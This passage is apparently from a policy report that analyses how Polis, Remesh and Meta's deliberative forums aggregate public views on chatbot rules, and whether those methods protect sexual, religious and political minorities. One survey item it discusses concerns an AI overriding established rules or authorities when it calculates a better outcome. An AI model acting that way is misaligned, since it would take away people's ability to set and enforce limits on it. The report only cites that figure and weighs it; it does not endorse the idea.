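The score makes it difficult to pass contested rules, whether they restrict a minority or protect it. If a restriction fails, the minority is no worse off than before the vote, but if a protection fails, its members must rely on whatever general principles remain in the constitution. One could defend the score as neutral, since a company arguably shouldn't write contested rules into a model in either direction, but a minority that already gets poor treatment from a chatbot needs new rules to pass.

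### How the number of groups changes the score

The score is the product of one number below 1 for each group, so it usually falls as the number of groups rises. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic's cut-off stayed the same.

| Number of opinion groups | Score if 90% agree in every group | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 | Share an evenly spread, wholly opposed minority must exceed to block a rule that 95% of everyone else supports |
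|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85.0% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 89.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92.2% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 93.7% | 1.3% |

*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation platform, in which Polis identified five opinion groups. A statement with 90% support in every group would have scored 0.59, compared with 0.81 in an exercise with two groups. Scores from exercises with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable. Using the lowest group's agreement rate instead of multiplying the rates would avoid this particular problem. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus roughly in this way, so 90% support in every group counts as 0.9 regardless of how many groups there are.

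Anthropic's cut-off would have fallen if every score had fallen, because the organisers took the best-scoring statements until they had enough ideas. The number of groups affects which rules get in by changing the order of the ranking.

In an invented example, one statement has 90% support among all kinds of participants, and a second has 98% support among most participants but only 40% among a particular tenth of them. If that tenth is part of the smaller of two groups, with 40% of participants, the statements score 0.81 and 0.82, so the second ranks slightly higher. If the software makes the tenth a third group, the scores become 0.73 and 0.38. The second statement goes from a safe place in the constitution to almost no chance of one, even though nobody has changed their vote.

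The number of groups is also less certain than it appears in a published result. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. About 75% of those with a reported number of groups had two. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, and each update starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone, it changed in 42, rising in 33 and falling in nine.

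Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. But if more than a third of such results change when one removes the software's memory of earlier votes, "two opinion groups" is a weak basis for a claim about protecting minorities. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary "significantly" with the groups chosen. Huang and colleagues report the two-group result but not how the constitution would have changed with three groups. They suggest sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices as future work, and the number of groups would be a good choice to test first.

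### Criticism of Polis and the developers' replies

Several critics object to the way Polis forms its groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that standard clustering can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. It suggests using "fair clustering" instead, a family of methods that try to represent participants more evenly. The criticism applies to the religious minority in the second invented case, whose members are split between two groups that both favour the restriction.

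The developers concede much of this. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that there is no one "right way" to detect groups and that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find, but defends the method as relatively predictable and easy to interpret. That defence is reasonable for a live consultation, where participants and officials need to follow what is happening, but weaker for Anthropic's exercise, because the organisers chose the rules after voting had ended and had time to try other methods.

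The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* also says that groups need not come from an algorithm. Organisers could instead define them by responses to hand-picked statements. If one of those statements were "I belong to a religious minority", the score could give the people who agreed with it a veto. Somebody would then have to make the political choice of which minorities deserve one. I'm not convinced that automatic clustering avoids political choices, since choosing a method that tends to miss small minorities also has political effects.

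Protecting a minority from rules it dislikes also doesn't guarantee that its own views are represented. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) criticises Polis for its list of the comments with the most overall support. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, only the first set will appear on that list. Group-aware consensus avoids this only by leaving out both sets, since each has almost no support in one of the groups, so neither group gets any of its own rules.

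Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, which compared a summary from Polis with summaries from two other methods. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a method based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. The trial measured how people felt about the summaries, so it doesn't establish that minorities would get better rules from that method.

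Polis also does not account for how much a statement matters to the person voting on it. A Muslim participant who sees a rule as a serious threat and another participant who mildly dislikes its wording both press "disagree", and their votes count the same. Small and colleagues say future work will look at letting participants mark a statement as important to them. This could help a small minority whose members feel strongly, though hostile participants could use it too.

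Another problem is that the software influences which statements people see. From 2018 to early 2025, according to Gelauff, it was designed to show participants popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone had accepted was 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone had rejected, other things being equal, and after 30 votes it was 961 times as likely. If Anthropic's modified version kept this feature, a protective statement that met a few unsympathetic voters early on might have received few further votes. Small and colleagues defend the general approach as a way to make the most of participants' time, because it favours statements that may build consensus or help to place people on the map.

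High agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff leaves open how much of this comes from the way the software selects statements. Because high agreement is so common, whatever the cause, the broad agreement that Huang and colleagues found in Anthropic's exercise is weak evidence that majorities and minorities want the same things from chatbots.

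In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that Polis produces "illusions of consensus", because it treats agreement as a pattern to find in votes on isolated statements, when people form opinions in relation to each other. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one experiment. He could see no substantive connections between the statements the software presented as a consensus.

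The developers did not respond to Connor's attempts to contact them, but they have defended the design elsewhere. Colin Megill, a co-founder of the Computational Democracy Project, said in 2022 that most people on social media read without writing, and that voting lets everyone take part with little effort. Small and colleagues add that having no reply threads makes it harder to drag a conversation off topic. The Uber consultation also supports their case, because supporters and opponents of the company agreed that drivers should have liability insurance. That agreement was real and useful, and an argument between the two camps might easily have obscured it.

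Connor's criticism is stronger when the aim is to learn about the conflict itself. If gay participants strongly oppose a rule that others mildly favour, the agreement score drops slightly at most. Discussion would at least let them explain the problem to the other voters, some of whom might change their minds. In Anthropic's exercise, participants could only vote, or submit a statement of their own and hope others saw it.

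In the Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology*, the developers accept that it is fair to ask whether Polis is meant to measure what people think or to bring them to agreement. The answer matters a lot to minorities, because someone looking for consensus can reasonably set aside a divisive statement, whereas someone surveying the public would want to know who was on each side.

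## What did the Collective Intelligence Project's assemblies and Global Dialogues record?

CIP's reports on its other exercises contain no vote in which a majority backed a restriction on a sexual, religious or political minority. This is weak evidence that there was no such conflict, because the reports contain hardly any questions that could have revealed one. The Global Dialogues have an advantage over Anthropic's exercise because CIP records participants' religion, age, gender and country, so it could show who was on each side of a question. But its summaries and blog posts don't break down any results by religion.

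### The assembly with OpenAI

Over two weeks in June 2023, the OpenAI assembly had 1,000 Americans rank statements about what they most wanted to ensure for AI to be safe. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) says the sample matched the national population by age, gender, income and region. CIP wanted to learn which risks deserved evaluations, meaning tests of how a model behaves. It wrote the seed statements around three themes, one of which was who uses AI or feels its effects, including "the differences and disparities between people", so the organisers had thought about unequal harm before the assembly began.

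CIP sorted the 136 statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. "Diversity & Inclusion", with 14 statements about how AI systems treat people of different religions, cultures, political views and genders, ranked eighth. "Accessibility & Who's Impacted", with nine statements about access and disproportionate effects, ranked 14th, ahead only of complaints about heavy-handed regulation.

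The ranking measured urgency, not approval, so it doesn't show that Americans were indifferent to minorities. A statement about AI romance illustrates the difference. "People are not getting overly attached to AI chatbots as romantic partners or friends" scored 37, among the bottom five, while the top statement scored 67. Yet when CIP asked a global sample directly in 2025, only 17% called AI romantic partners acceptable. The samples and dates differ, but the most likely explanation is that many people disapprove of such relationships and still have bigger worries about AI.

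None of the statements printed in the report names a sexual, religious or political minority. The statement closest to protecting minorities came third. It asked for controls "able to detect hate speech", planned violence and live-streamed violence, as well as for fact checking and for AI not to answer harmful questions. Because it combines so many demands, nobody can tell how much of its support came from concern about hate speech. The demand that AI not answer harmful questions could hurt a minority if whoever applies it regards questions about homosexuality as harmful.

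CIP moderated this assembly by much the same criteria as Anthropic's, and the report doesn't give the number of statements CIP removed. CIP deleted one statement that called for humankind to stop dabbling in AI altogether, because CIP could not act on it. The deletion was reasonable for an exercise about evaluations, but it left no measure of how many participants agreed with the statement. CIP's example of a nonsense statement is "Kkk", which was probably a random keypress but is also the abbreviation of the Ku Klux Klan. In a similar list in an earlier post, the example is "Nnn".

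Participants could also write free comments, which gave details the ranking could not. In one, a visually impaired person who relied heavily on AI still worried about whether companies would develop it responsibly. CIP later invited six participants to a roundtable with OpenAI, where one of them said, "We need a voice for the voiceless". More than 300 people had volunteered for further conversations, and CIP contacted the first few who responded. It therefore selected people partly by how quickly they replied, and not by how much AI affected them.

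### Taiwan and the remaining assemblies

The work in Taiwan was about how government policy, and an event called the Ideathon, should respond to generative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's overview of the assemblies gives no statements, votes or participant numbers for Taiwan, so it doesn't show whether a conflict involving a minority came up. One could well have, since the topics included bias and discrimination.

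CIP drew the participants in its pilot on AI and democracy from the White House's Summit for Democracy. CIP also says it partnered with the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, but it does not describe what the two asked or found.

Looking back after nine months, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that the public was far less divided than policymakers seemed to be. It had found "only a few divisive statements for every few hundred consensus statements". This is far too little evidence to justify optimism about minorities. The OpenAI assembly could not measure division because its participants never voted for or against a statement, and in both company exercises moderators had removed offensive statements before anyone counted. The topics also made agreement likely, since few people object to understanding how AI works or to using it to help people.

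In the same post, CIP said it had used representative samples with OpenAI and Anthropic because they were simple and guaranteed some diversity, but it accepted that some decisions may call for "particularly affected voices". A rule about gay users would be an obvious example. CIP also noted that online tools exclude people who lack access to them or the skill to use them.

### How a Global Dialogue works

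A Global Dialogue combines an ordinary survey with a written discussion on Remesh.

1. **Recruitment.** Prolific, an online recruitment service, supplies about 1,000 people. In reply to a reader, the Collective Intelligence Project called them a "stratified representative sample", meaning one in which set groups get a planned share of the places. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, use the more modest term "online purposive sampling", which means that organisers pick people to get a suitable mix and don't draw them at random. Hadfield works at CIP and Konya at Remesh, so the cautious description comes from insiders.
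2. **Questions.** Some questions have fixed answers, and CIP repeats a core set in every round to track changes. Others present scenarios or come from partners.
3. **Translation.** AI software translates the material. CIP mentions this without explaining how it checks the translations, which could matter for a word such as "romantic".
4. **Answers and votes.** For an open question, participants write an answer and then evaluate answers from other people. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes two kinds of vote on Remesh. Participants can agree or disagree with one answer, or choose between two.
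5. **Prediction.** The software fills in the missing votes with the help of a language model and patterns in the votes people did cast, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).
6. **Agreement by segment.** The software combines real and predicted votes with participants' demographic details. For each segment, such as women or people under 35, it calculates:

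agreement in a segment = members who agree, by real or predicted vote ÷ all members of the segment

This last step differs from Polis in a way that could help minorities. Polis forms groups from participants' votes, whereas on Remesh the organisers define the groups beforehand and can look for answers that all of them support. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants belong to a small religion. An answer proposing that chatbots present the majority's faith first gets agreement from 760 of the other 950 but only ten of the 50. Agreement is 77% overall but 20% among the 50. Polis might have put the 50 into larger groups, hiding their opposition, but Remesh makes it obvious if the organisers made religion a segment.

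The predicted votes are a weak point. If only eight of the 50 evaluated that answer, the other 42 votes in the calculation are guesses. Software that learns mostly from the majority might predict agreement where there was none.

### Seven rounds

Hadfield and Konya list the rounds and their sizes. A note in the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives the dates of the third, fourth and sixth rounds, and the other dates follow from the order of the rounds.

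| Round | Date | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before March 2025 | 1,280 | About 60 |
| 2 | Before March 2025 | 1,105 | About 55 |
| 3 | March 2025 | 971 | 63 |
| 4 | May 2025 | 1,050 | 57 |
| 5 | Between May and August 2025 | 1,057 | About 60 |
| 6 | August 2025 | 1,037 | About 60 |
| 7 | After August 2025 | 1,022 | 65 |

CIP's counts for the dated rounds differ from these by up to 15 people, perhaps because of different rules for excluding incomplete responses. The seven rounds add up to 7,522 people. Of CIP's two totals for the series, "more than 6,000" is correct, though cautious, and 10,000 is far too high for any six of these rounds.

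The list dates from February 2026, so it would not include later rounds. At the end of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project planned to expand in the Global South, introduce panels that follow the same people over time, and publish a yearly index of trust in AI and expectations of it.

Hadfield and Konya also measured how closely the samples match the world's population. Their index is:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the world)

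A perfect match gives 1. The average for religion was 0.81, so about 19% of the sample would have had to belong to a different religion to match the world. The average for religion within each country was 0.50. A sample can have the right share of Muslims worldwide but the wrong share in Indonesia or France. This mismatch limits what a breakdown by religion could show, as does the small size of many groups.

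### What CIP asked about religion, sexuality and politics

The table lists the published results closest to these subjects. They come from CIP's 2025 Index, its review of that year, its post on emotional support, and a post by Agnew, CIP's research director. CIP often paraphrases its questions, so the table follows the wording of its summaries.

| Subject | Overall result | Widest gap reported |
|---|---|---|
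| AI's social impact on personal relationships | Not given | 13% agreement in Central Asia, 88% in Central America |
| Has felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% | Arabic-speaking regions reject the idea, Southern Europe is open to it; no percentages |
| Trusts faith and community leaders | 44.2%, against 56.6% for AI chatbots | None given |
| AI should "override established rules or authorities" if it calculates a better outcome | 28% | None given |
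| AI companions are acceptable for lonely people | 54% | None given |
| AI romantic partners are acceptable | 17% | None given |
| Children's attachment to AI should meet with active discouragement | 73.1% | None given |

None of these questions proposes a rule about a sexual, religious or political minority. The summaries don't cover how a chatbot should discuss homosexuality, criticism of a religion or an unpopular party, or whether it should follow the moral views of the local majority. In its call for partners, the Collective Intelligence Project suggested "AI and faith" as a possible topic for a special dialogue, but no such dialogue appears in the summaries. The public dataset may contain more than the summaries.

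The question about overriding rules is the most relevant to the problem of a hostile majority. A gay user in a country that bans homosexuality might want a chatbot to answer despite the law. But an AI that is willing to override rules could also ignore a law against discrimination, so support for overriding rules isn't clearly good or bad for minorities. CIP doesn't indicate which rules participants had in mind.

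The gap between Central Asia and Central America was the widest CIP found on any question in its dialogue on human-AI relationships. CIP concluded that cultural variation of this kind "proves that top-down, universal AI governance will fail". This evidence is weak support for such a broad claim. CIP doesn't print the exact question or the number of people in either region, and 13% and 88% are one in eight and seven in eight, rounded, so each region could have had as few as eight respondents.

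Even if the gap is real, CIP's argument leaves out minorities within each region. A single global rule can impose one culture's values on others. But if a developer responds by giving every region the behaviour its majority prefers, a gay man in a conservative country gets the rules his neighbours prefer and can't choose different ones. CIP calls for "pluralistic system design", which could mean adapting to regions or to individual users, and these would affect him very differently. A direct question about this choice would have been among the most useful a Global Dialogue could ask.

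The published evidence on religion is indirect. Agnew reports that people who had never thought an AI might be conscious varied more across cultures (divergence score 0.327) than people who had (0.239). She suggests that cultural or religious worldviews may influence this scepticism. She may be right, but she compares regions and languages rather than religions. Arabic speakers include Christians and atheists, and Southern Europe has Muslims. CIP records religion, so it could have tested the idea directly.

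Of the results in the table, the one about children comes closest to majority support for a restriction. Nearly three-quarters of participants wanted adults to discourage children from becoming attached to AI. CIP describes this as a task for schools and parents, so it isn't a rule for chatbots, and CIP doesn't mention a minority here. Even so, it could affect some children more than others. A gay teenager who can't talk to his parents may have few confidants besides AI, and his parents may be the ones discouraging him. CIP also found that more than 80% of people considered AI a valuable educational tool for children, so most participants did not want to keep children away from it entirely.

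### AI romance as an unpopular choice

The Collective Intelligence Project reports in its Index that 17% of people found it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI and that 11% would personally consider it. Its post on emotional support gives these figures as nearly one in five and more than one in ten, though 17% is closer to one in six. Agnew adds that people would consider such a relationship "should AI become advanced enough", so someone could be open to a future AI and have no interest in today's chatbots.

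These figures probably come from the fourth round, in May 2025, because the post describes a survey of around 1,058 people, the number CIP gives for that round. A note in the post lists three pooled rounds, but CIP attaches it to the trust figures, not the romance figures. In a sample of 1,058, about 180 people would be those who found AI romance acceptable, and about 116 would be those who would consider it.

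Both groups are opinion minorities, since the survey established only that they gave the less common answer to a question, most likely about something they had never done. They are not a sexual minority in the usual sense, which refers to traits such as being gay or bisexual. Some might argue that the ridicule a person with an AI partner may face resembles the past treatment of sexual minorities. The people in both groups could be gay or straight, and the figures don't show whether gay participants were more or less accepting than others.

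The figures also don't show that the remaining 83% want chatbots to refuse romantic conversations. CIP doesn't print the full range of answers, so some of them may have been undecided. Others may disapprove of AI romance without wanting to ban it, as many people do with gambling. To learn whether the majority supports a restriction, CIP would have had to ask whether a chatbot should refuse. Acceptance also depends heavily on the purpose of the relationship, as 54% accepted AI companions for lonely people.

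If a developer treated the 17% as a vote and banned romantic conversations, almost all the harm would fall on the people who want them. A rule against discussing homosexuality would also fall mainly on a minority, with far more serious consequences. AI romance is therefore a fairly good test of whether a consultation identifies the people a popular rule would harm. CIP's published figures are useful for showing how many people hold the minority opinion, but they don't show why those people hold it or what they would lose.

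Age may matter too. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) describes a separate survey of nearly 10,000 people in six major economies. Almost half of young adults thought AI romantic companionship would improve human happiness over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over. This doesn't contradict CIP's 17%, because expecting a benefit is different from finding something acceptable. But it suggests that a single overall percentage may hide a large difference between generations, and CIP's summaries don't break down the AI romance results by age.

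### "Both majority signals and minority concerns"

In its review of 2025, CIP claims that its methods "capture both majority signals and minority concerns". The summaries consist mostly of overall percentages, so the claim about majority signals is easy to confirm.

The second half is partly true for opinion minorities. CIP publishes the size of several unpopular views. It also reports that 13.7% of participants knew someone who had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI, a serious problem affecting relatively few people that a report covering only majorities might have left out. Agnew also describes why people disagreed about whether an AI might be conscious. Those who thought it might be cited personal experiences, while the others tended to reject the idea outright. She prints five answers with the number of participants who agreed with each, from 34 to 49, but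 not how many people evaluated them or which groups they came from.

The summaries offer no such evidence, and no breakdowns of responses, for sexual, religious or political minorities. CIP does publish other breakdowns when it considers them informative. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, its report on the sixth round, says that 53% of people aged 18 to 35 used AI daily, compared with 42% of older adults, and that rural residents used it less than urban ones. The report also compares trust across world regions.

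CIP's method also works against the claim, because it uses what CIP calls "bridging-based" aggregation, which favours answers that different groups share. An answer that matters intensely to Muslim participants but to hardly anyone else would therefore do badly. To find such answers, an analyst would need to look for high agreement in one segment and low agreement elsewhere. Remesh calculates the percentages needed for this, but CIP's summaries don't include an example.

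This approach couldn't cover some minorities unless CIP also recorded the relevant trait. Hadfield and Konya's index covers country, gender, age, religion and whether people live in a city or the countryside, but not sexuality or political allegiance. They chose traits that have authoritative data for nearly every country, which is sensible for a measure of global representativeness but excludes people whom governments don't count.

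CIP could fairly reply that these are summaries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* refers readers to a full report with regional breakdowns, an open dataset and separate findings for each round. Outsiders can therefore check the results and look for patterns that CIP didn't report, though so far they seem to have had other interests. CIP says more than 500 people from 30 countries took part in a challenge to build on the data. One of the projects it lists concerns gender, language and power in the Global South, but none has a title that mentions religion or sexuality.

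The summaries also need checking against each other. In its review of 2025, CIP states that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. In other posts, CIP reports 37% or 38% agreement with nearly the same statement, and gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The review most likely uses the figure from the trust question by mistake. An error like this presents a minority view as a majority one, which could do real harm on a question about a vulnerable group.

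### Evaluations built on public answers

CIP also turns public input into tests of AI models through a platform called Weval. One project in the United States asked roughly 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in an AI system. It produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and CIP reports "over 70% consensus across political groups". In this project, CIP built political allegiance into the design rather than relying on software to detect it.

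The headline figure is hard to interpret, however. CIP doesn't say in its review whether each group had to reach 70% separately. If only the average had to, a criterion accepted by 90% of liberals, 80% of moderates and 40% of conservatives would qualify even though most conservatives rejected it. The three groups also show little about the views of socialists, libertarians or supporters of small parties, who are much closer to being political minorities than American conservatives or liberals. And people can agree that a chatbot should be neutral while disagreeing about whether a particular answer on abortion is neutral.

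In another project, CIP tests "digital twins", AI models that imitate the answers of a person or group. It compares their predictions with what people in that group said in the Global Dialogues, to see whether a model reproduces, distorts or erases their views. CIP planned to make such tests a standard part of model evaluation in 2026, as companies begin to offer AI agents.

This could help minorities, since a developer would learn that its model misjudges, for example, what Hindus outside India want. But a twin might reproduce the most common view in a group and miss members who disagree. Suppose 70% of a religious community disapprove of same-sex relationships. A twin that always disapproves would match most members but misrepresent every gay member who doesn't share that view. A test would catch this only if it compared the whole spread of answers within the community, not just the most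 common one.

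## What did Meta's Community Forums record about offensive topics, viewpoints and intimacy?

In Meta's 2023 forum, large majorities wanted chatbots to be inoffensive and opposed romantic ones. Majorities in all four countries also backed a condition meant to protect marginalised groups. None of the proposals mentioned homosexuality, religion or political dissent, so the forum recorded no conflict over them. The published summaries of the 2024 forum describe no proposals that mention these topics either, although two of its five countries, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, criminalise same-sex relations.

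### How the 2023 forum worked

Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all countries where it has many users. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed about 16,300 members of its panels there, and about a third were interested in taking part. The organisers invited most of these volunteers to deliberate and put the rest in a control group, which took the same two surveys without briefing or discussion. In the end, 1,545 people deliberated over a weekend in October and 1,108 completed the control surveys.

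Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say the results generalise to each country's population. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and by race in the United States. But people who will spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who won't. Comparing participants with the control group can't show such a difference, because the control group's members had also volunteered.

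Several organisations shared control of the agenda. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural research. BIT wrote the educational materials, and an advisory committee vetted the briefings and supplied many of the experts. Each of the 38 proposals came with background information and arguments for and against it, but Chang and colleagues do not say who drafted the proposals.

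The participants met by video in 166 groups of about ten, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil. Each group then agreed on questions for the experts.

A small minority would have had few or no members in most such groups. For example, if 5% of participants belonged to a particular religion and the organisers assigned people at random, about 60% of groups of ten would have had no member of that religion. In most of the other groups, a single member would have had to persuade everyone else that a question about that religion was worth putting to the experts.

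### Topics that some people might find offensive

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Three of the proposals on offence would have let chatbots "give responses in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive". They differed in the type of chatbot and in whether users had to know about it. The table shows the percentage of participants in favour before and after deliberation.

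| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default" | 66.0 → 73.3 | 60.9 → 65.5 | 68.4 → 66.0 | 62.8 → 67.1 |
| A chatbot with an entertaining character may give such responses | 52.4 → 45.7 | 37.5 → 44.8 | 42.5 → 49.2 | 45.1 → 52.7 |
| A chatbot designed as an assistant may give such responses | 45.0 → 37.3 | 33.0 → 33.3 | 38.4 → 40.7 | 42.3 → 38.3 |
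| All chatbots may give such responses if users are informed | 56.0 → 49.7 | 41.1 → 41.9 | 47.9 → 50.8 | 44.5 → 50.7 |

After deliberation, the three permissive proposals won a majority in only three of 12 cases, each time narrowly. With about 400 participants per country, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so a result of 50.7% could easily correspond to minority support in the population. Support was lowest for the assistant, the kind of chatbot a gay teenager would be most likely to ask for information.

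Social Media Today, a trade publication, wrote that most participants were "okay with chatbots addressing potentially offensive topics", but this is wrong for most of the proposals and countries. Chang and colleagues make a subtler mistake in the opposite direction. They conclude that participants were not enthusiastic about "having AI chatbots be offensive", but the proposals also covered inoffensive answers on topics that offend some people.

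### Does opposing offence mean wanting silence?

About two-thirds or more of participants in each country wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default. The wording of the proposals doesn't show that participants also wanted chatbots to stay silent about subjects such as homosexuality.

The phrase "in ways, or on topics" asks about both manner and topic, so a single answer cannot express different opinions on the two. For example, a participant might want a chatbot to explain same-sex marriage to anyone who asks but never to tell jokes about gay people.

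The proposals also don't specify who takes offence. Some religious conservatives would be offended by a chatbot that explains how to come out to one's parents, and gay users by one that calls their relationships sinful. A participant who opposed offensive responses may have had either case in mind, and in the second case would have been voting to protect the minority.

The wording "by default" also matters, because a user can usually change a default. After deliberation, at least 69% of participants in every country agreed that users should be able to control how predictable a chatbot is. Control over predictability isn't quite the same as control over offensive topics, but the result suggests that many participants did not want one fixed setting for everyone.

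The totals themselves show that some supporters of an inoffensive default did not want a general ban. The same people rated all the proposals, so if the percentages supporting two of them add up to more than 100, some participants must have supported both:

minimum share supporting both = share supporting the first + share supporting the second − 100%

In Brazil, 73.3% supported the inoffensive default, and 49.7% would let all chatbots give potentially offensive responses to informed users. At least 23% therefore supported both, nearly a third of those who wanted the default. The minimum overlap was 18% in the United States, 17% in Spain and 7% in Germany. People who supported both presumably wanted a chatbot to avoid offence unless the user knew what to expect.

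These results don't show that participants would have welcomed conversations about homosexuality. In each country, between 32% and 38% opposed potentially offensive responses even when users were informed. They probably included people who didn't want chatbots to discuss a minority, as well as people who were thinking of racist jokes. To distinguish these groups, the forum would have needed a more specific proposal, such as that a chatbot should answer factual questions about same-sex relationships even where many people find the subject offensive.

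### Whose perspectives should a chatbot give?

The proposals on perspectives, which covered where a chatbot should look for viewpoints when it explains the trade-offs on a topic, came closest to addressing minorities. In each of two pairs, the proposals differed only in a condition. In one version the chatbot would draw on national or local organisations "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". In the other it would do so "unless the perspectives are inconsistent with fundamental human rights or marginalize some groups".

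| Source of perspectives (% in favour, before → after) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's national organisations, regardless | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |
| User's national organisations, with the condition | 53.4 → 61.3 | 57.5 → 70.4 | 59.5 → 68.1 | 51.4 → 62.4 |
| User's local organisations, regardless | 45.8 → 45.9 | 24.9 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 29.2 | 32.5 → 40.5 |
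| User's local organisations, with the condition | 58.3 → 56.7 | 57.1 → 68.0 | 54.5 → 64.2 | 50.2 → 63.3 |
| International organisations, even against local or national views | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |
| Country where the chatbot was created | 72.4 → 77.4 | 41.4 → 51.4 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 44.6 → 57.7 |
| Local media and national guidance, even against the maker's values | 66.6 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 71.2 | 68.8 → 75.2 | 58.3 → 64.0 |

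The versions with the condition are protective, though rather general. After deliberation, only these versions had majority support, and they had it everywhere. In Germany the condition raised support by about 40 points. This is the best evidence in any of Meta's forums that a majority cares how chatbots treat minorities, and it counts against reading the votes on offence as hostility.

Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether an organisation respected human rights and marginalised groups than about whether it was local, national or international. This fits the results from Germany and Spain well, but fits those from Brazil less well. In Brazil, adding the condition that organisations respect these rights and groups raised acceptance of local organisations by only 11 points. Even after deliberation, nearly 44% of Brazilian participants would have accepted national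 organisations regardless of how they treated marginalised groups.

The wording does not specify which groups count as marginalised. A participant might have been thinking of disabled people, poor people or an ethnic minority, and might not have extended the same protection to gay people. In a dispute over same-sex marriage, people would disagree about whether a perspective marginalises someone, and the proposals do not specify who would decide.

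The last row of the table shows that in all four countries, slightly more people supported citing local media and national guidance that contradict the chatbot maker's values than supported drawing on national organisations provided they don't marginalise people. These two proposals can conflict. If a company's values include equal treatment of gay users but national guidance calls homosexuality a disorder, the chatbot would cite that guidance under the first proposal but avoid organisations that marginalise people under the second. At least 42% of Germans and 43% of Spaniards supported both. They may have had no such case in mind, because nobody asked them to choose between the two.

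BIT analysed a sample of the discussions and reported some of the arguments. Some participants wanted international sources for widely accepted matters, such as respect for human rights, with local perspectives added for nuance. One Spanish participant wanted information from international organisations "adapted to the local level". Many groups treated human rights as a baseline but struggled to decide what counts as "widely accepted", and acknowledged that this makes universal standards hard to impose. It would have been useful to know whether anyone mentioned gay rights, since countries disagree about them far more than about matters such as torture.

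BIT describes Brazil as an outlier whose participants considered local perspectives critical. The survey only partly supports this. Brazilian support for international organisations fell by almost eight points, but at 62% it was higher than in Spain or the United States. 77% of Brazilians also wanted perspectives from the country where the chatbot was created, which for Meta's chatbot is the United States. The groups in BIT's sample may have been unusual, or people may have stressed local views in discussion without wanting to exclude others.

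### Romance and closeness

CIP's surveys covered whether romantic relationships with AI were acceptable, but not whether chatbots should refuse them. Meta's forum came closer to the second question, because the strictest of its three proposals was to train chatbots to "limit conversations to friendly companionship only, not romantic relationships".

| Proposal (% in favour, before → after) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
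|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| Users may interact in any way they desire "within legal bounds", informed or not | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |

As in CIP's surveys, this restriction would burden people who hold a minority opinion, so the large majority in favor of it weren't voting against a sexual minority.

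The 78% support in Brazil is also less firm than it seems. At least 42% of Brazilians backed both the limit on romance and the freedom to interact with chatbots in any legal way they wanted. It is hard to see how a developer could follow both. Some people may tend to agree with reasonable-sounding principles in surveys. Others may not have thought of romance when they backed the proposal on freedom, which didn't mention it.

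The phrase "within legal bounds" has the same drawback as the principle on law-abiding responses in Anthropic's constitution. It would not disadvantage gay users in the four countries that took part, where same-sex relationships are legal, but in Nigeria it might exclude any conversation that helps a gay couple. BIT found that American participants cared particularly about legality. A legal limit is less likely to trouble people whose own relationships are legal.

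Participants were more accepting of chatbots helping with relationships between people. Between 52% and 62% in each country supported this after deliberation if the other person knew about the AI, and between 18% and 29% supported it if the other person didn't. Neither proposal mentions the sex of the couple, so participants could have been picturing a man and a woman, and the results can't show whether they would support the same help for gay users.

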